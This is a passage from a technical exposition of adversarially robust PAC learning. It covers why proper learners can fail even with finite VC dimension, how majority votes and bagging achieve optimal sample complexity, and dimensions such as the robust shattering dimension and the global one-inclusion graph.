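Two inputs are enough to show the main idea. Suppose the inputs are the real numbers 0 and 10, both labeled positive, and the adversary can move each by at most 1. Their perturbation sets, [−1, 1] and [9, 11], are disjoint.

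The class has one classifier for each string of two bits. Each 1 in the string marks an input on which the classifier makes a robust error. The classifier is negative at one point near each marked input, which causes the error, and positive everywhere else. No two classifiers share a negative point.

| String | Negative at | Robust error on 0 | Robust error on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | nowhere | no | no |
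| 10 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| 01 | 10.1 | no | yes |
| 11 | 0.2 and 10.2 | yes | yes |

All four classifiers label the unperturbed examples 0 and 10 correctly, so they err only when there is an adversary. The last two columns contain every possible pattern of errors, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples and its VC dimension v is at least 2.

The original class, however, has VC dimension d = 1 because it shatters no pair of points. Shattering two points would require two classifiers that are negative at the first point, one positive at the second and one negative there. But each point on the line is negative under at most one classifier.

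The same construction works for any number n of inputs with disjoint perturbation sets. It gives 2^n classifiers, and v is at least n while d stays at 1.

### A guessing game

The class in the table is still easy to learn, because a learner can return the classifier for 00, which makes no errors. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues took 3m inputs and kept only the classifiers whose strings contain exactly m ones, so every remaining classifier makes robust errors on exactly m of the inputs.

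With m = 1 there are three inputs and three classifiers, each of which fails on a different input. Suppose the distribution is uniform over two of the inputs, both labeled positive, and the learner does not know which two. The classifier that fails only on the missing input has zero robust risk, so the problem is realizable. After one example, the learner can rule out the classifier that fails on the input it has seen, but the other two fit the example equally well. If it picks the wrong one, its robust risk is 1/2. Averaged over the possible distributions, this happens half the time, so the learner's expected robust risk is 1/4.

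For general m, the distribution is uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs, and the learner receives m examples. The argument has four steps.

1. The learner has seen at most m of the 2m inputs that occur. At least half of the inputs it has not seen also occur, and nothing in the sample tells it which ones.
2. It must return a classifier that fails on m inputs. The best it can do is to choose one that fails only on unseen inputs, and on average at least m/2 of these occur.
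3. Each input that occurs has probability 1/(2m), so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4. This is an average over all the possible sets of 2m inputs, so for at least one set the expected risk is at least 1/4.
4. Let q be the probability that the robust risk exceeds 1/8 on that set. Since the risk is never above 1, its expected value is at most q + (1 − q)/8. For this to reach 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

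So for every m, there is a class of VC dimension 1 such that, for any proper learner given m examples, some realizable distribution makes its robust risk exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

### Defeating every sample size at once

For a fixed m, more data solves the problem, because a learner that has seen all 2m inputs can determine which classifier to return. To make the learner fail at every sample size with a single class, Montasser and colleagues built a class H_m for each m, on its own set X_m of 3m inputs, and let H be the union of these classes. All the perturbation sets are disjoint.

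This union needs a change because a classifier built for X₅ is positive throughout the perturbation sets of X₇, so a learner could use it on X₇ and make no errors. The construction therefore makes every classifier in H_m negative on the inputs in all sets other than X_m. A classifier built for one set is then wrong on every example from another.

The repair does not raise the VC dimension. A private point cannot belong to a shattered pair, because only one classifier labels it negative. Two original inputs cannot form a shattered pair either. If they come from the same set, every classifier gives them the same label, and if they come from different sets, no classifier labels both positive.

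For every m and every proper learner, there is a distribution on X_m for which the learner, given m examples, has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Since 1/7 is more than 10%, no sample size guarantees a proper learner a robust risk of at most 1/8 with probability 90%. RERM would succeed on any one of these distributions with enough examples, because each has only finitely many inputs. But PAC learning requires a single sample size that works for all distributions.

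### Why a vote escapes

All examples in these distributions are positive, and at any point in their perturbation sets at most one classifier in H_m predicts negative. A majority vote of any three classifiers in H_m therefore predicts positive throughout those sets and has zero robust risk. The learner can identify from a single example which X_m the data come from, and hence which classifiers to combine. The vote is improper because every member of H makes robust errors somewhere on X_m.

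With m = 10, for example, H_m has 30,045,015 classifiers. On any given input, a third of them make a robust error, but any single perturbation causes an error in at most one of them.

Montasser proved in 2026 that something similar holds for RERM on every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable setting. Let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S of n examples, and compare two averages over a fresh example (x, y):

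A = average of Pr over S [ some z in U(x) has h_S(z) ≠ y ]

B = average of max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [ h_S(z) ≠ y ]

A is the expected robust risk of a single run of RERM, and it need not shrink as n grows. B shrinks like d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. They differ because the adversary in A can choose z after seeing the classifier, while in B it must choose one z for each x before the sample is drawn. B is therefore an ordinary learning problem. If we replace every x with its chosen z, RERM's classifier fits the altered sample perfectly, and the classical theory bounds its error.

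The adversary can defeat a majority vote only with a single z that at least half of the voters misclassify, and B limits how often such a z exists. This is why an improper learner can succeed on every class of finite VC dimension.

### Which methods the theorem covers

The lower bound assumes only that the learner's output belongs to H. It therefore applies to RERM with any tie-breaking rule, and to a learner that penalizes complexity or picks the best of several trained models on held-out data. In the 2023 thesis, Montasser points out that it also applies to minimizing any surrogate loss, such as the smooth losses that adversarial training uses. All of these methods are proper if they return a single network of the chosen architecture.

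Enlarging the class to include majority votes does not fix RERM. Suppose the new class contains every majority vote of three members of H. A vote in which the same classifier appears twice makes the same predictions as that classifier alone, so RERM over the larger class may return the same classifier as before. Bagging avoids this by training the classifiers that vote on different random samples.

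### When a proper learner succeeds

RERM succeeds whenever v is finite, as it is for linear classifiers with norm balls. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, in the realizable setting, a proper learner can also succeed if it knows the distribution of the inputs. In the guessing game, the learner would then know which inputs never occur.

Another condition depends only on H and applies to every perturbation map. It concerns how closely members of H can match a majority vote of other members. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, defined the projection number of H, written k here. It is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with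 it.

- For thresholds, k = 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is the same as their median.
- For intervals, including empty and unbounded ones, k = 3. The earlier vote among [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3], which no single interval can match, shows why k is not 2, since only one of the three dissents at each point from 0 to 3. With k = 3, an interval has to match the vote only where all three agree.
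- For halfspaces in p dimensions, k = p + 2.
- For classifiers that each label one point positive, k is infinite. A vote among many of them is negative everywhere, with at most one dissenter at any point, but no member of the class is negative everywhere. Adding the classifier that is always negative brings k down to 2.

The class in the impossibility theorem also has an infinite projection number, because no member of the class matches the vote of all the classifiers in H_m.

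Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that if k is finite, a proper learner succeeds in the realizable setting with a number of examples of order

(k d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

whatever the perturbation map. Their learner runs RERM on random subsets of the sample and then looks for a member of H that imitates the vote. Suppose this member is wrong at some perturbation z of an example that the learner left out. Then at least a fraction 1/k of the voters must be wrong at z, because otherwise the member would have agreed with a correct majority. An adversary facing the vote itself has to fool half of the voters, so being proper makes the adversary's task easier, and the factor k log k in the bound reflects this.

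Halfspaces in the plane show how this can help when v is unbounded. Place 2^n points on a circle, one for each string of n bits. Take n inputs with positive labels, and let the perturbation set of the i-th input contain the circle points whose strings have a 1 in position i. A line can separate any one circle point from the rest. The halfspace that is negative only at that point makes robust errors on exactly the inputs whose positions have a 1 in the point's string. Any subset of the n inputs can therefore be the set of errors, so v is at least n. After n/2 examples, RERM may return a halfspace that fails on every input missing from its sample. But d = 3 and k = 4 for any n, so the number of examples that Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner needs does not grow with n.

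A finite projection number is sufficient for proper robust learning but not necessary for a given perturbation map. The integer-list class has an infinite projection number, yet a proper learner can succeed on it by choosing at random among lists that are far apart. Relaxing the robust loss does not always make proper learning possible, but *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* gives one family of relaxed losses for which finite VC dimension is enough.

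### How artificial is the counterexample?

The counterexample works with an ordinary adversary, whose perturbation sets can be balls of a fixed radius, even on a line, as in the two-input example. Its classifiers are much stranger, because each is wrong only at isolated points and the construction deliberately excludes any classifier without such errors. If we added, for each m, one classifier that is positive throughout the perturbation sets of X_m, a proper learner could solve every problem in the proof after a single example. Practical classes may still have this problem. They usually contain very simple classifiers, such as a network that gives the same answer everywhere, but a constant answer is of little use when the data contain both labels.

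The counterexample also needs very large perturbation sets, because each input must have a private point for every classifier that fails on it. For m = 10, this means about ten million points per input. The largest sample size at which the construction makes the learner fail therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of perturbations. If the perturbation sets have a bounded size, v is finite and RERM succeeds with enough samples.

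This is only partly reassuring for images. As noted earlier, a small colour image can have up to 17^3072 perturbations, which is enough to allow a counterexample with m of about 4,500. A proper learner could therefore fail with about that many examples on a problem that a vote of three classifiers solves without any data.

The theorem of Montasser and colleagues shows that finite VC dimension and a large sample cannot by themselves guarantee that adversarial training will work, even with perfect optimization. Any such guarantee must also use some other property of the networks, the data or the perturbations. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners fail in this way on any neural network class of practical interest, so the theorem does not show that this is why adversarially trained networks make more robust errors on new data than on their training data.

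## How many examples does robust learning need?

A majority vote can succeed where every member of H fails, but the first general proof of this gave a very large bound on the number of examples. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues gave an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation map. In the realizable setting, it needs on the order of d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The factor d* can grow exponentially with d. For d = 10, it can reach 2,047, which makes d·d* 20,470, compared with a factor of 10 in ordinary learning. The 2019 paper left open whether the dependence on d could be linear instead, and two papers from August and September 2026 proved that it can.

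### Boosting over every perturbation

The 2019 learner looks for a majority vote that is correct on every perturbation of every training example, yet depends on only a few of those examples. Given m examples, it takes five steps.

1. It runs RERM on every subset of s training examples, where s is a fixed multiple of d, and collects the resulting classifiers in a pool.
2. It inflates the sample by replacing each example with all of its perturbations, each with the example's label. The inflated sample may be infinite.
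3. It makes the inflated sample finite again. If exactly the same classifiers in the pool err on two perturbations, no vote among the pool can be right on one and wrong on the other, so the learner keeps only one of them. Sauer's lemma, with the roles of points and classifiers swapped, limits how many perturbations remain.
4. It builds a vote by boosting. Each round gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong, then adds a classifier from the pool whose weighted error is below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are correct at every point.
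5. It thins the vote to a random selection of order d* classifiers, which still has a correct majority at every point.

Boosting works only if the pool always contains a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. By the classical theory, for any weights on the finite sample, there are s points in it such that every classifier in H that labels them correctly has weighted error below 1/3. These s points are perturbations of at most s training examples. Running RERM on those examples gives a classifier that is correct on all their perturbations, including the s points.

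The final vote makes no robust errors on the training sample, which by itself guarantees nothing about new data. The guarantee comes from a compression argument. Each voter depends on s training examples, so the whole vote depends on only k of the m examples, where k is of order d·d*. The other m − k examples act as a test set. A vote with robust risk above ε would pass this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k), and there are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is therefore at most

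(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

With k = 20,470 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls to 5% only at about 6.4 million examples, even ignoring the constant factor in k. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the learner calls RERM on the order of m^d times, which is 10^30 for d = 10 and m = 1,000 examples.

The factor d* enters the bound because the compression argument counts the examples behind every voter. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro thought better compression schemes might improve the bound. Their 2022 paper, *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, obtains a linear dependence on d in an easier problem, where the learner receives all the unlabelled test examples together and has to label only those. The guarantee also compares the learner with a more restrictive notion of the best robust error.

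### Fixing the perturbation before the classifier

In 2026, Montasser replaced compression with bagging. In each run, the learner chooses t between m/4 and m − 1 at random, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and applies RERM to them. After a number of runs of order d* + log(1/δ), the learner outputs the majority vote. In the realizable setting, its robust risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

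The key step is to move the maximum over perturbations outside the average over trained classifiers, as described in the previous section. Let a(x, y) be the maximum, over perturbations z in U(x), of the probability that RERM trained on a random sample mislabels z. The worst z for each x does not depend on the sample, so the classical theory applies.

The classical bound on the average of a(x, y) is of order d/m times a logarithmic factor. To remove the logarithm, Montasser bounds the average of a(x, y)², which is the probability that two classifiers trained on independent samples both mislabel the same chosen perturbation. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, had proved that in ordinary learning the probability that two such classifiers both err is of order d/m, without the logarithm. A majority vote can fail on an example only if a(x, y) is at least 1/2. By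 Markov's inequality, the probability that a(x, y) is at least 1/2 is at most four times the average of a(x, y)².

This argument uses many independent samples, but the learner has only one. Montasser therefore treats the m training examples as the whole population and draws m − 1 of them with replacement. Any given example is missing from such a draw with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. RERM can err on that example only when it is missing, so the error rate among the draws that miss it is at most e times the error rate among all draws. So if we leave out one example, form the vote from the rest, and test the vote on that example, it makes a robust error for only order d of the m possible choices of example. A left-out example has the same distribution as a new one, so the expected robust risk is of order d/m.

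Leave-one-out arguments are also common in ordinary learning, but *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) explains why a classical one fails against an adversary. The learner in that argument uses both the training inputs and the test input to choose its prediction. An adversary's test input is a perturbation z, which does not come from the training distribution, and two perturbations of the same x can lead the learner to different predictions. Bagging avoids this problem because it fixes the whole vote before z arrives.

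### A proof by counting

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently found a different proof and published it in September. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2, runs RERM on the examples it kept, and repeats. The exact version takes a majority vote of the classifiers trained on all 2^m subsets of the sample. In the realizable case, the proof needs only counting. Hanneke, Shaeiri and Montasser all report that language models helped them develop their ideas.

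Suppose some member of H is robustly correct on all m examples. For each example i, form the vote from all subsets of the other examples and test it on example i. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote makes a robust error. For each of these, fix a witness, which is a perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote mislabels. The claim is that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

**Many subsets give classifiers that err on many witnesses.** Each of the q examples is omitted from half of all 2^m subsets. At least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets mislabel the example's witness, because their majority vote does. So each witness is mislabeled by the classifiers from at least a quarter of all subsets, and the average number of witness errors per subset is at least q/4.

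Let g be the fraction of subsets whose classifiers err on at least q/5 witnesses. No classifier errs on more than q witnesses, so the average number of errors is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. This bound reaches q/4 only if g is at least 1/16.

**There are few patterns of error.** Each classifier produces a pattern of right and wrong answers on the q witnesses. The witnesses and their labels are fixed, so Sauer's lemma applies, and for q ≥ d the class H produces at most (eq/d)^d patterns. At least 2^m/16 subsets lead to patterns with q/5 or more errors. By the pigeonhole principle, some single pattern with r ≥ q/5 errors comes from at least

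2^m / (16 (eq/d)^d)

subsets.

If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a classifier that is correct on every perturbation of that example, including its witness zᵢ. A classifier can therefore be wrong at zᵢ only if its subset omits example i. All the subsets whose classifiers produce the single pattern must omit the same r examples, and at most 2^(m−r) ≤ 2^(m−q/5) subsets do so.

Comparing the two counts gives

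2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 · 163^d. The inequality fails for d = 1, where it would require 4,096 ≤ 2,610, and fails by more for larger d or q. So q is at most 60d.

For example, a class of VC dimension d = 1 produces at most 61 patterns on q = 60 witnesses, so some pattern with at least 12 errors would come from at least one in 976 subsets (16 × 61). This is a contradiction, because a subset can produce that pattern only if it omits 12 particular examples, and only one in 4,096 subsets does.

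Once we have fixed the witnesses, the argument no longer uses the perturbation map, so the perturbation sets can be infinite. The argument needs the vote because, if we tested single classifiers, each would have its own witnesses, and we would have no common list of q points to apply Sauer's lemma to.

The bound limits the expected robust risk of a vote trained on m examples to 60d/(m + 1). With d = 10, 12,000 examples are enough to keep this risk below 5%. The classical formula of Blumer and colleagues requires about 12,800 examples to keep ordinary risk at 5% for the same d, but its guarantee holds with high probability and not just on average.

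Hanneke and Shaeiri get a high-probability bound in the robust case by forming a separate vote from the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then taking the majority of these votes. Each vote can be tested on the next example, which lets them show that the average robust risk of the votes is small with high probability. If the final majority is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the votes are wrong there, so the majority's robust risk is at most twice the average. This gives a sample complexity of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

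### When no classifier is perfect

Montasser and colleagues (2019) reduce the agnostic setting to the realizable one. The learner first uses RERM to find the largest part of the sample on which some member of H makes no robust errors. The problem is realizable there, so the learner can take any realizable learner that achieves robust risk 1/3 with probability 2/3 and boost it until the vote is robustly correct on that whole part. The vote then makes no more robust errors on the full sample than the best member of H does. A compression argument extends this guarantee to new data.

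If the realizable learner needs M examples for those modest targets, the agnostic one needs a number of order

(M/ε²) log²(M/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε².

For bagging, M is of order d. Montasser used the reduction in this way and came within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate.

Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the logarithms by changing how the learner counts votes. A simple majority vote can double the voters' average error. Suppose that on 20% of examples half of the voters are wrong at the same perturbation, and that all voters are right elsewhere. The voters' average robust risk is then 10%, but a majority vote that breaks the ties the wrong way has a robust risk of 20%. In the realizable setting this factor of 2 only changes the constant, but in the agnostic setting the learner has to come within ε of the best risk in H, and doubling the error can prevent that.

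Their learner therefore keeps the fraction of voters that answer "positive" at each point, and uses a held-out third of the sample to choose how large this fraction must be for a positive answer. If this threshold were chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on a negative example would be the largest fraction of positive votes at any of its perturbations, and on a positive example it would be the largest fraction of negative votes. The expected error of a random threshold is therefore the average of these largest fractions, with no doubling, and at least one threshold does no worse than this average.

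Write R* for the smallest robust risk in H. The learner's robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R* + C ( √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

for a universal constant C. This gives an agnostic sample complexity of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and it recovers the realizable rate when R* = 0. Between these cases, fewer errors by the best classifier mean fewer examples. For small ε, a problem with R* = 1% needs about a fiftieth as many examples as one with R* = 50%. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) had just proved the same kind of bound for ordinary learning, and Hanneke and Shaeiri use one of its lemmas to choose the threshold.

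Both rates are the best possible for a bound that covers every perturbation map. One such map is U(x) = {x}, which makes robust learning the same as ordinary learning. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the optimal rates for ordinary learning, which are also of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one.

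### The price in training runs

No learner can train on all 2^m subsets, so in practice it samples them. The dual dimension d* determines how many classifiers the sample needs to reflect the full vote at every point at once, and on the order of d* are enough here. The exponential dependence on d is therefore now in the number of training runs instead of the number of examples. With d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the learner needs on the order of 2,000 runs of RERM. For linear classifiers, where d* equals d, it needs on the order of d runs.

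The two 2026 learners differ in the total number of runs they need. Hanneke and Shaeiri's sampled version uses on the order of d* + log(m/δ) runs for each of about 3m/4 values of t. Montasser's learner chooses t at random for each run, so it needs only on the order of d* + log(1/δ) runs in total. In both methods the runs are independent and can be done in parallel, whereas each round of boosting can start only after the previous one finishes.

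Ordinary learning needs far fewer runs. In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022), Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging reaches the optimal realizable rate using a number of runs that grows only logarithmically with the sample size. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy then proved that three runs are enough, each on a separate third of the data.

Montasser proved that robust learning allows no such saving in general. In his theorem, the learner can access H only by calling RERM as an oracle, a subroutine whose workings it cannot see. For every d and every sample size m, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls can fail. Its robust risk is above 1/5, with probability at least 1/3, on some realizable problem in the family.

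The smallest case, with d = 1 and d* = 3, shows why two calls are not enough. Suppose RERM has returned the classifiers f₁ and f₂. In Montasser's construction, there are then two points u and v with the following labels.

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | Every other classifier in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | negative | positive | positive |
| v | negative | positive | negative |

Both f₁ and f₂ give u and v the same label, so a learner that knows H only through them cannot tell u from v. Every other classifier in H, including the one with zero robust risk, labels u positive and v negative. If a test example is equally likely to be a positive one that the adversary can move to u or a negative one it can move to v, then any labels the learner gives the two points are wrong half the time on average. Access to a third classifier from H would let the learner tell the points apart.

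For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can disagree with all the rest of H at a given point. The d* − 1 classifiers that the learner has received split into two groups of 2^d − 1. One group disagrees with the rest of H at u and the other at v, so again each of them gives u and v the same label.

More training data does not help, because the inputs come in a huge number of blocks, each a separately shuffled copy of the same set of points. The test example almost certainly falls in a block the learner has never seen. The class is also so large that many bad classifiers fit any sample of size m perfectly, and RERM almost never returns the good one. For d = 1 and m = 10, the construction uses about 1.8 × 10^38 classifiers, and all but one of them make a robust error on 2,999 of every 3,000 examples. A learner that knew the class explicitly could solve the problem without calling RERM, so the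 theorem limits only methods that use RERM as a black box.

### What "no additional statistical cost" means

Hanneke and Shaeiri write that robustness has "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". They mean that, for any class of finite VC dimension with enough variety for the usual lower bounds to hold, the number of examples that robust learning needs on its hardest combination of distribution and perturbation map is within a constant factor of the number that ordinary learning needs on its hardest distribution.

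The statement does not compare the two problems on the same distribution. On an easy distribution, an ordinary learner may need far fewer examples than the worst-case bound, while a robust learner still needs many. Robust learning can also need fewer examples than ordinary learning for a particular perturbation map, such as the earlier one that lets the adversary turn any input into any other.

The number of examples in the statement is also only what is needed to get close to R*, and a stronger adversary can raise R*. In the earlier threshold example with four points, a radius of 2 raised R* to one half, and no amount of data would bring the robust error below that.

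Finally, the theorems assume that RERM is exact. In the counting proof, this guarantees that a classifier that is wrong at a witness was not trained on the corresponding example. Adversarial training is inexact, so a network may train on an example and still misclassify one of its perturbations. The bound of 60d then no longer follows.

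## What exactly decides whether a class can be learned robustly?

If the VC dimension d of a class is finite, some learner succeeds on it against every perturbation map. Robust learning can also be possible when d is infinite, because a strong adversary can make most classifiers in a large class useless. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues gave two examples in which d is infinite and robust learning is still easy.

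One is the earlier case in which H contains every classifier and the adversary can turn any input into any other. In the realizable setting, the learner then needs only one example to know which constant classifier to output.

In the other, the inputs are infinite lists of numbers, and H contains all halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The adversary can change every feature after the first p by any amount. As before, only halfspaces that ignore the corruptible features are useful, so the learner can delete those features and learn a halfspace in p dimensions. This takes a number of examples proportional to p.

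RERM also succeeds in both examples because the adversarial VC dimension v is finite. A finite d and a finite v are thus separate guarantees, and an example below shows that a class can be easy to learn robustly even when both are infinite.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. A robust classifier must be correct on every point in the perturbation set U(x), so a natural replacement counts the perturbation sets that H can label in every possible way. Montasser and colleagues proposed this measure in 2019. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) named it VC_U in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* and showed that it governs how many labels a learner needs when unlabelled data are plentiful.

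VC_U(H) is the largest k for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_k such that, for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_k, some single member of H labels every point of U(xᵢ) as yᵢ for all i. It equals d when U(x) contains only x, and it never exceeds d. It is 1 in the first example above and p in the second. For linear classifiers and Euclidean balls, it matches an older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can shatter with a given margin.

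A finite VC_U is necessary for robust learning, for the same reason that a finite d is necessary for ordinary learning. If H can label k perturbation sets in every way, a learner cannot use the labels of the sets in its sample to predict the labels of the others.

But it is not sufficient. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019 with pairs of balls that touch at one point. On a line, let the adversary move each input by at most 1, and let pair i consist of the inputs 10i and 10i + 2. The perturbation sets of these two inputs are intervals that meet only at 10i + 1. Every classifier in H is positive on the rest of the left interval and negative on the rest of the right one, and H contains every combination of labels for the touching points.

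No interval of length 2 is entirely positive under one classifier and entirely negative under another, so VC_U is 0, but no learner succeeds. Given 2m pairs, we can construct a distribution by flipping a coin for each pair to include either only the left input, labelled positive, or only the right input, labelled negative. The problem is realizable because some member of H gives every touching point the right label. After m examples, the learner has seen nothing from at least half of the pairs. It can only guess the labels of their touching points, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/4, however large m is.

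### The robust shattering dimension

VC_U does not capture this difficulty because it requires H to give both labels to the same perturbation set. In the example, the two labels belong to different inputs, which the adversary can move to the same point.

The robust shattering dimension, written RS here, allows for this. It is the largest k for which there are points z₁, …, z_k, each with two inputs xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ that the adversary can move to zᵢ, such that H can handle every choice of labels. To handle a choice, some member of H must be positive on all of U(xᵢ⁺) wherever the chosen label is positive, and negative on all of U(xᵢ⁻) wherever it is negative. The touching points satisfy this condition, so RS is infinite in that example. If xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the same input for every i, the condition reduces to the one for VC_U. In general,

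VC_U ≤ RS ≤ d.

Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning needs at least on the order of (RS + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (RS + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. To get the RS/ε term in the realizable bound, they give one of the k pairs probability 1 − 8ε and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the others. They again choose which input of each pair occurs by flipping a coin. Most examples then come from the common pair, so a learner needs on the order of k/ε examples to see half of the rare pairs. Until then, the unseen pairs have a total probability of at least 4ε. The learner guesses wrong on half of them on average, so its expected risk is at least 2ε.

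Together with the upper bounds of 2026, this places the realizable sample complexity between RS/ε and d/ε, ignoring constants and the term for δ. The bounds match for halfspaces in p dimensions when the adversary is limited to a bounded norm ball. RS and d are then both p + 1, because halfspaces can shatter whole balls that are far enough apart. In other cases, the gap between RS and d is infinite.

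### Learners that see perturbations of training points only

One such case also shows a limit on local learners, which include most learners in this field. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it has access to H, the training examples and their perturbation sets, but not to U at any other input. Adversarial training is local because it perturbs only the training data. The 2019 boosting learner and bagging are also local because they use U only through RERM.

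Their 2022 example has three inputs aₙ, bₙ and cₙ for each n. Every classifier in H labels aₙ positive and bₙ negative, and H contains every way of labelling the points cₙ. For each n, the adversary can move exactly one of aₙ and bₙ to cₙ. It can also move cₙ to either aₙ or bₙ, so no classifier in H is robustly correct on cₙ. Therefore, cₙ never occurs as an original input in a realizable problem.

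A learner given U needs no data. It gives each cₙ the label of the input that can be perturbed into it, so its robust risk is zero.

A local learner cannot do this. Suppose that the distribution is uniform over aₙ and bₙ for 3m values of n, and that coin flips decide which of the two can reach cₙ. After m examples, at least 2m of the triples do not appear in the sample. In each of these, the learner's label for cₙ is wrong with probability 1/2. A wrong label causes a robust error on one input, which has probability 1/(6m). The expected robust risk is therefore at least

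2m × 1/2 × 1/(6m) = 1/6.

This is an average over the coin flips, so for every local learner and every m, some perturbation map makes the expected risk at least 1/6.

In this example d is infinite, because H shatters the points cₙ. The adversarial VC dimension v is infinite too, because for each n, whether a classifier makes a robust error on the input that can reach cₙ depends only on the label it gives cₙ. RS is 0, since no cₙ is within reach of both a robustly positive and a robustly negative input.

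This example is consistent with the theorem that bagging, a local learner, needs only on the order of d examples in the realizable setting, because that theorem requires a finite d. If we keep only N triples, d is N, and bagging succeeds with on the order of N examples. The argument above shows that no local learner can succeed with N/3 examples, so bagging is close to the best local learner here, although a learner that uses U at test time needs no examples. In general, knowing U everywhere can make an unlearnable class learnable only when d is infinite, though it may reduce the number of examples needed when d is finite.

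This knowledge is often available in practice. If each pixel may change by at most ρ, we know U(x) for every image, not only those in the training set. Montasser and colleagues mention randomized smoothing as a non-local method, because it uses the perturbation set of the test input to make a prediction.

### The global one-inclusion graph

To find a learner that is nearly optimal for each pair of H and U, Montasser and colleagues extended the one-inclusion graph, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994. The vertices of the original graph are the labellings that H produces on n fixed points, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at a single point. For thresholds on three points, the graph is a path through the four labellings − − −, − − +, − + + and + + +.

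Suppose a learner knows the labels of all the points but one. If two labellings fit what it knows, an edge joins them, and the learner must choose between them. An orientation of the graph gives each edge a direction, and the learner chooses the labelling that the edge points to. If we hide each point's label in turn, the number of errors equals the out-degree of the true labelling, which is the number of edges that leave it. Haussler and colleagues showed that some orientation keeps every out-degree at or below d, which makes the expected risk at most d/n. For the path of thresholds, we can direct every edge to the right, so that no labelling has more than one outgoing edge.

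This leave-one-out argument fails against an adversary because the graph changes with the perturbation z that the learner receives. The global one-inclusion graph avoids the problem by covering all possible datasets in advance. For a given n, it has the following parts.

1. **Vertices.** Each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors.
2. **Edges.** Two datasets are neighbours if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. There is one edge for each z that lies in both U(x) and U(x′).
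3. **Orientation.** An edge stands for a dilemma. A learner that has the n − 1 shared examples and receives z cannot tell whether z came from x or from x′, and either answer is wrong for one of them. The edge points to the dataset whose label the learner chooses.
4. **Adversarial out-degree.** For each dataset, this is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. An example with many outgoing edges counts once, because a single misclassified perturbation is enough for a robust error.

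Any orientation of the graph's edges defines a learner. Given n − 1 training examples and a test input z, the learner lists as candidates all labelled examples that could have been perturbed into z and that form a vertex together with the training examples. Each positive candidate has an edge to each negative one. If all the edges of some candidate point towards it, the learner outputs that candidate's label. Two candidates with opposite labels cannot both qualify, because the edge between them points only one way. The learner's expected robust risk is at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n.

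For example, with two touching pairs and n = 2, four datasets take one input from each pair. They form a square, with an edge between any two datasets that differ in one pair. If the edges all point the same way around the square, every dataset has an out-degree of 1, which corresponds to an error rate of 1/2. No orientation does better, because four edges shared among four datasets always give an average out-degree of 1. With k pairs, the datasets form a k-dimensional cube with 2^k vertices and k·2^(k−1) edges. The average out-degree is then k/2 under every orientation, so the error rate stays at 1/2.

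In the example that defeats local learners, the graph has no edges because no positive example shares a perturbation with a negative one. There are no dilemmas, so the learner needs no data.

The nearly optimal learner uses the orientation whose largest adversarial out-degree is smallest. In the realizable setting, its worst-case expected robust risk with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. For example, if some learner has a worst-case risk of 1% with 1,000 examples, this one has a risk of at most 4% with 1,999.

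The proof uses the other learner to construct an orientation. For each example in a dataset of size 2n, it trains the learner on n random draws from the dataset that miss the example. If the learner then makes a robust error on the example with probability below 1/2, the proof directs the example's edges towards the dataset. This rule never directs an edge both ways, because the learner gives a single answer at z, which is wrong for one end. A learner with low risk therefore gives an orientation with low out-degrees, and the best orientation is at least as good.

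### A dimension that decides learnability

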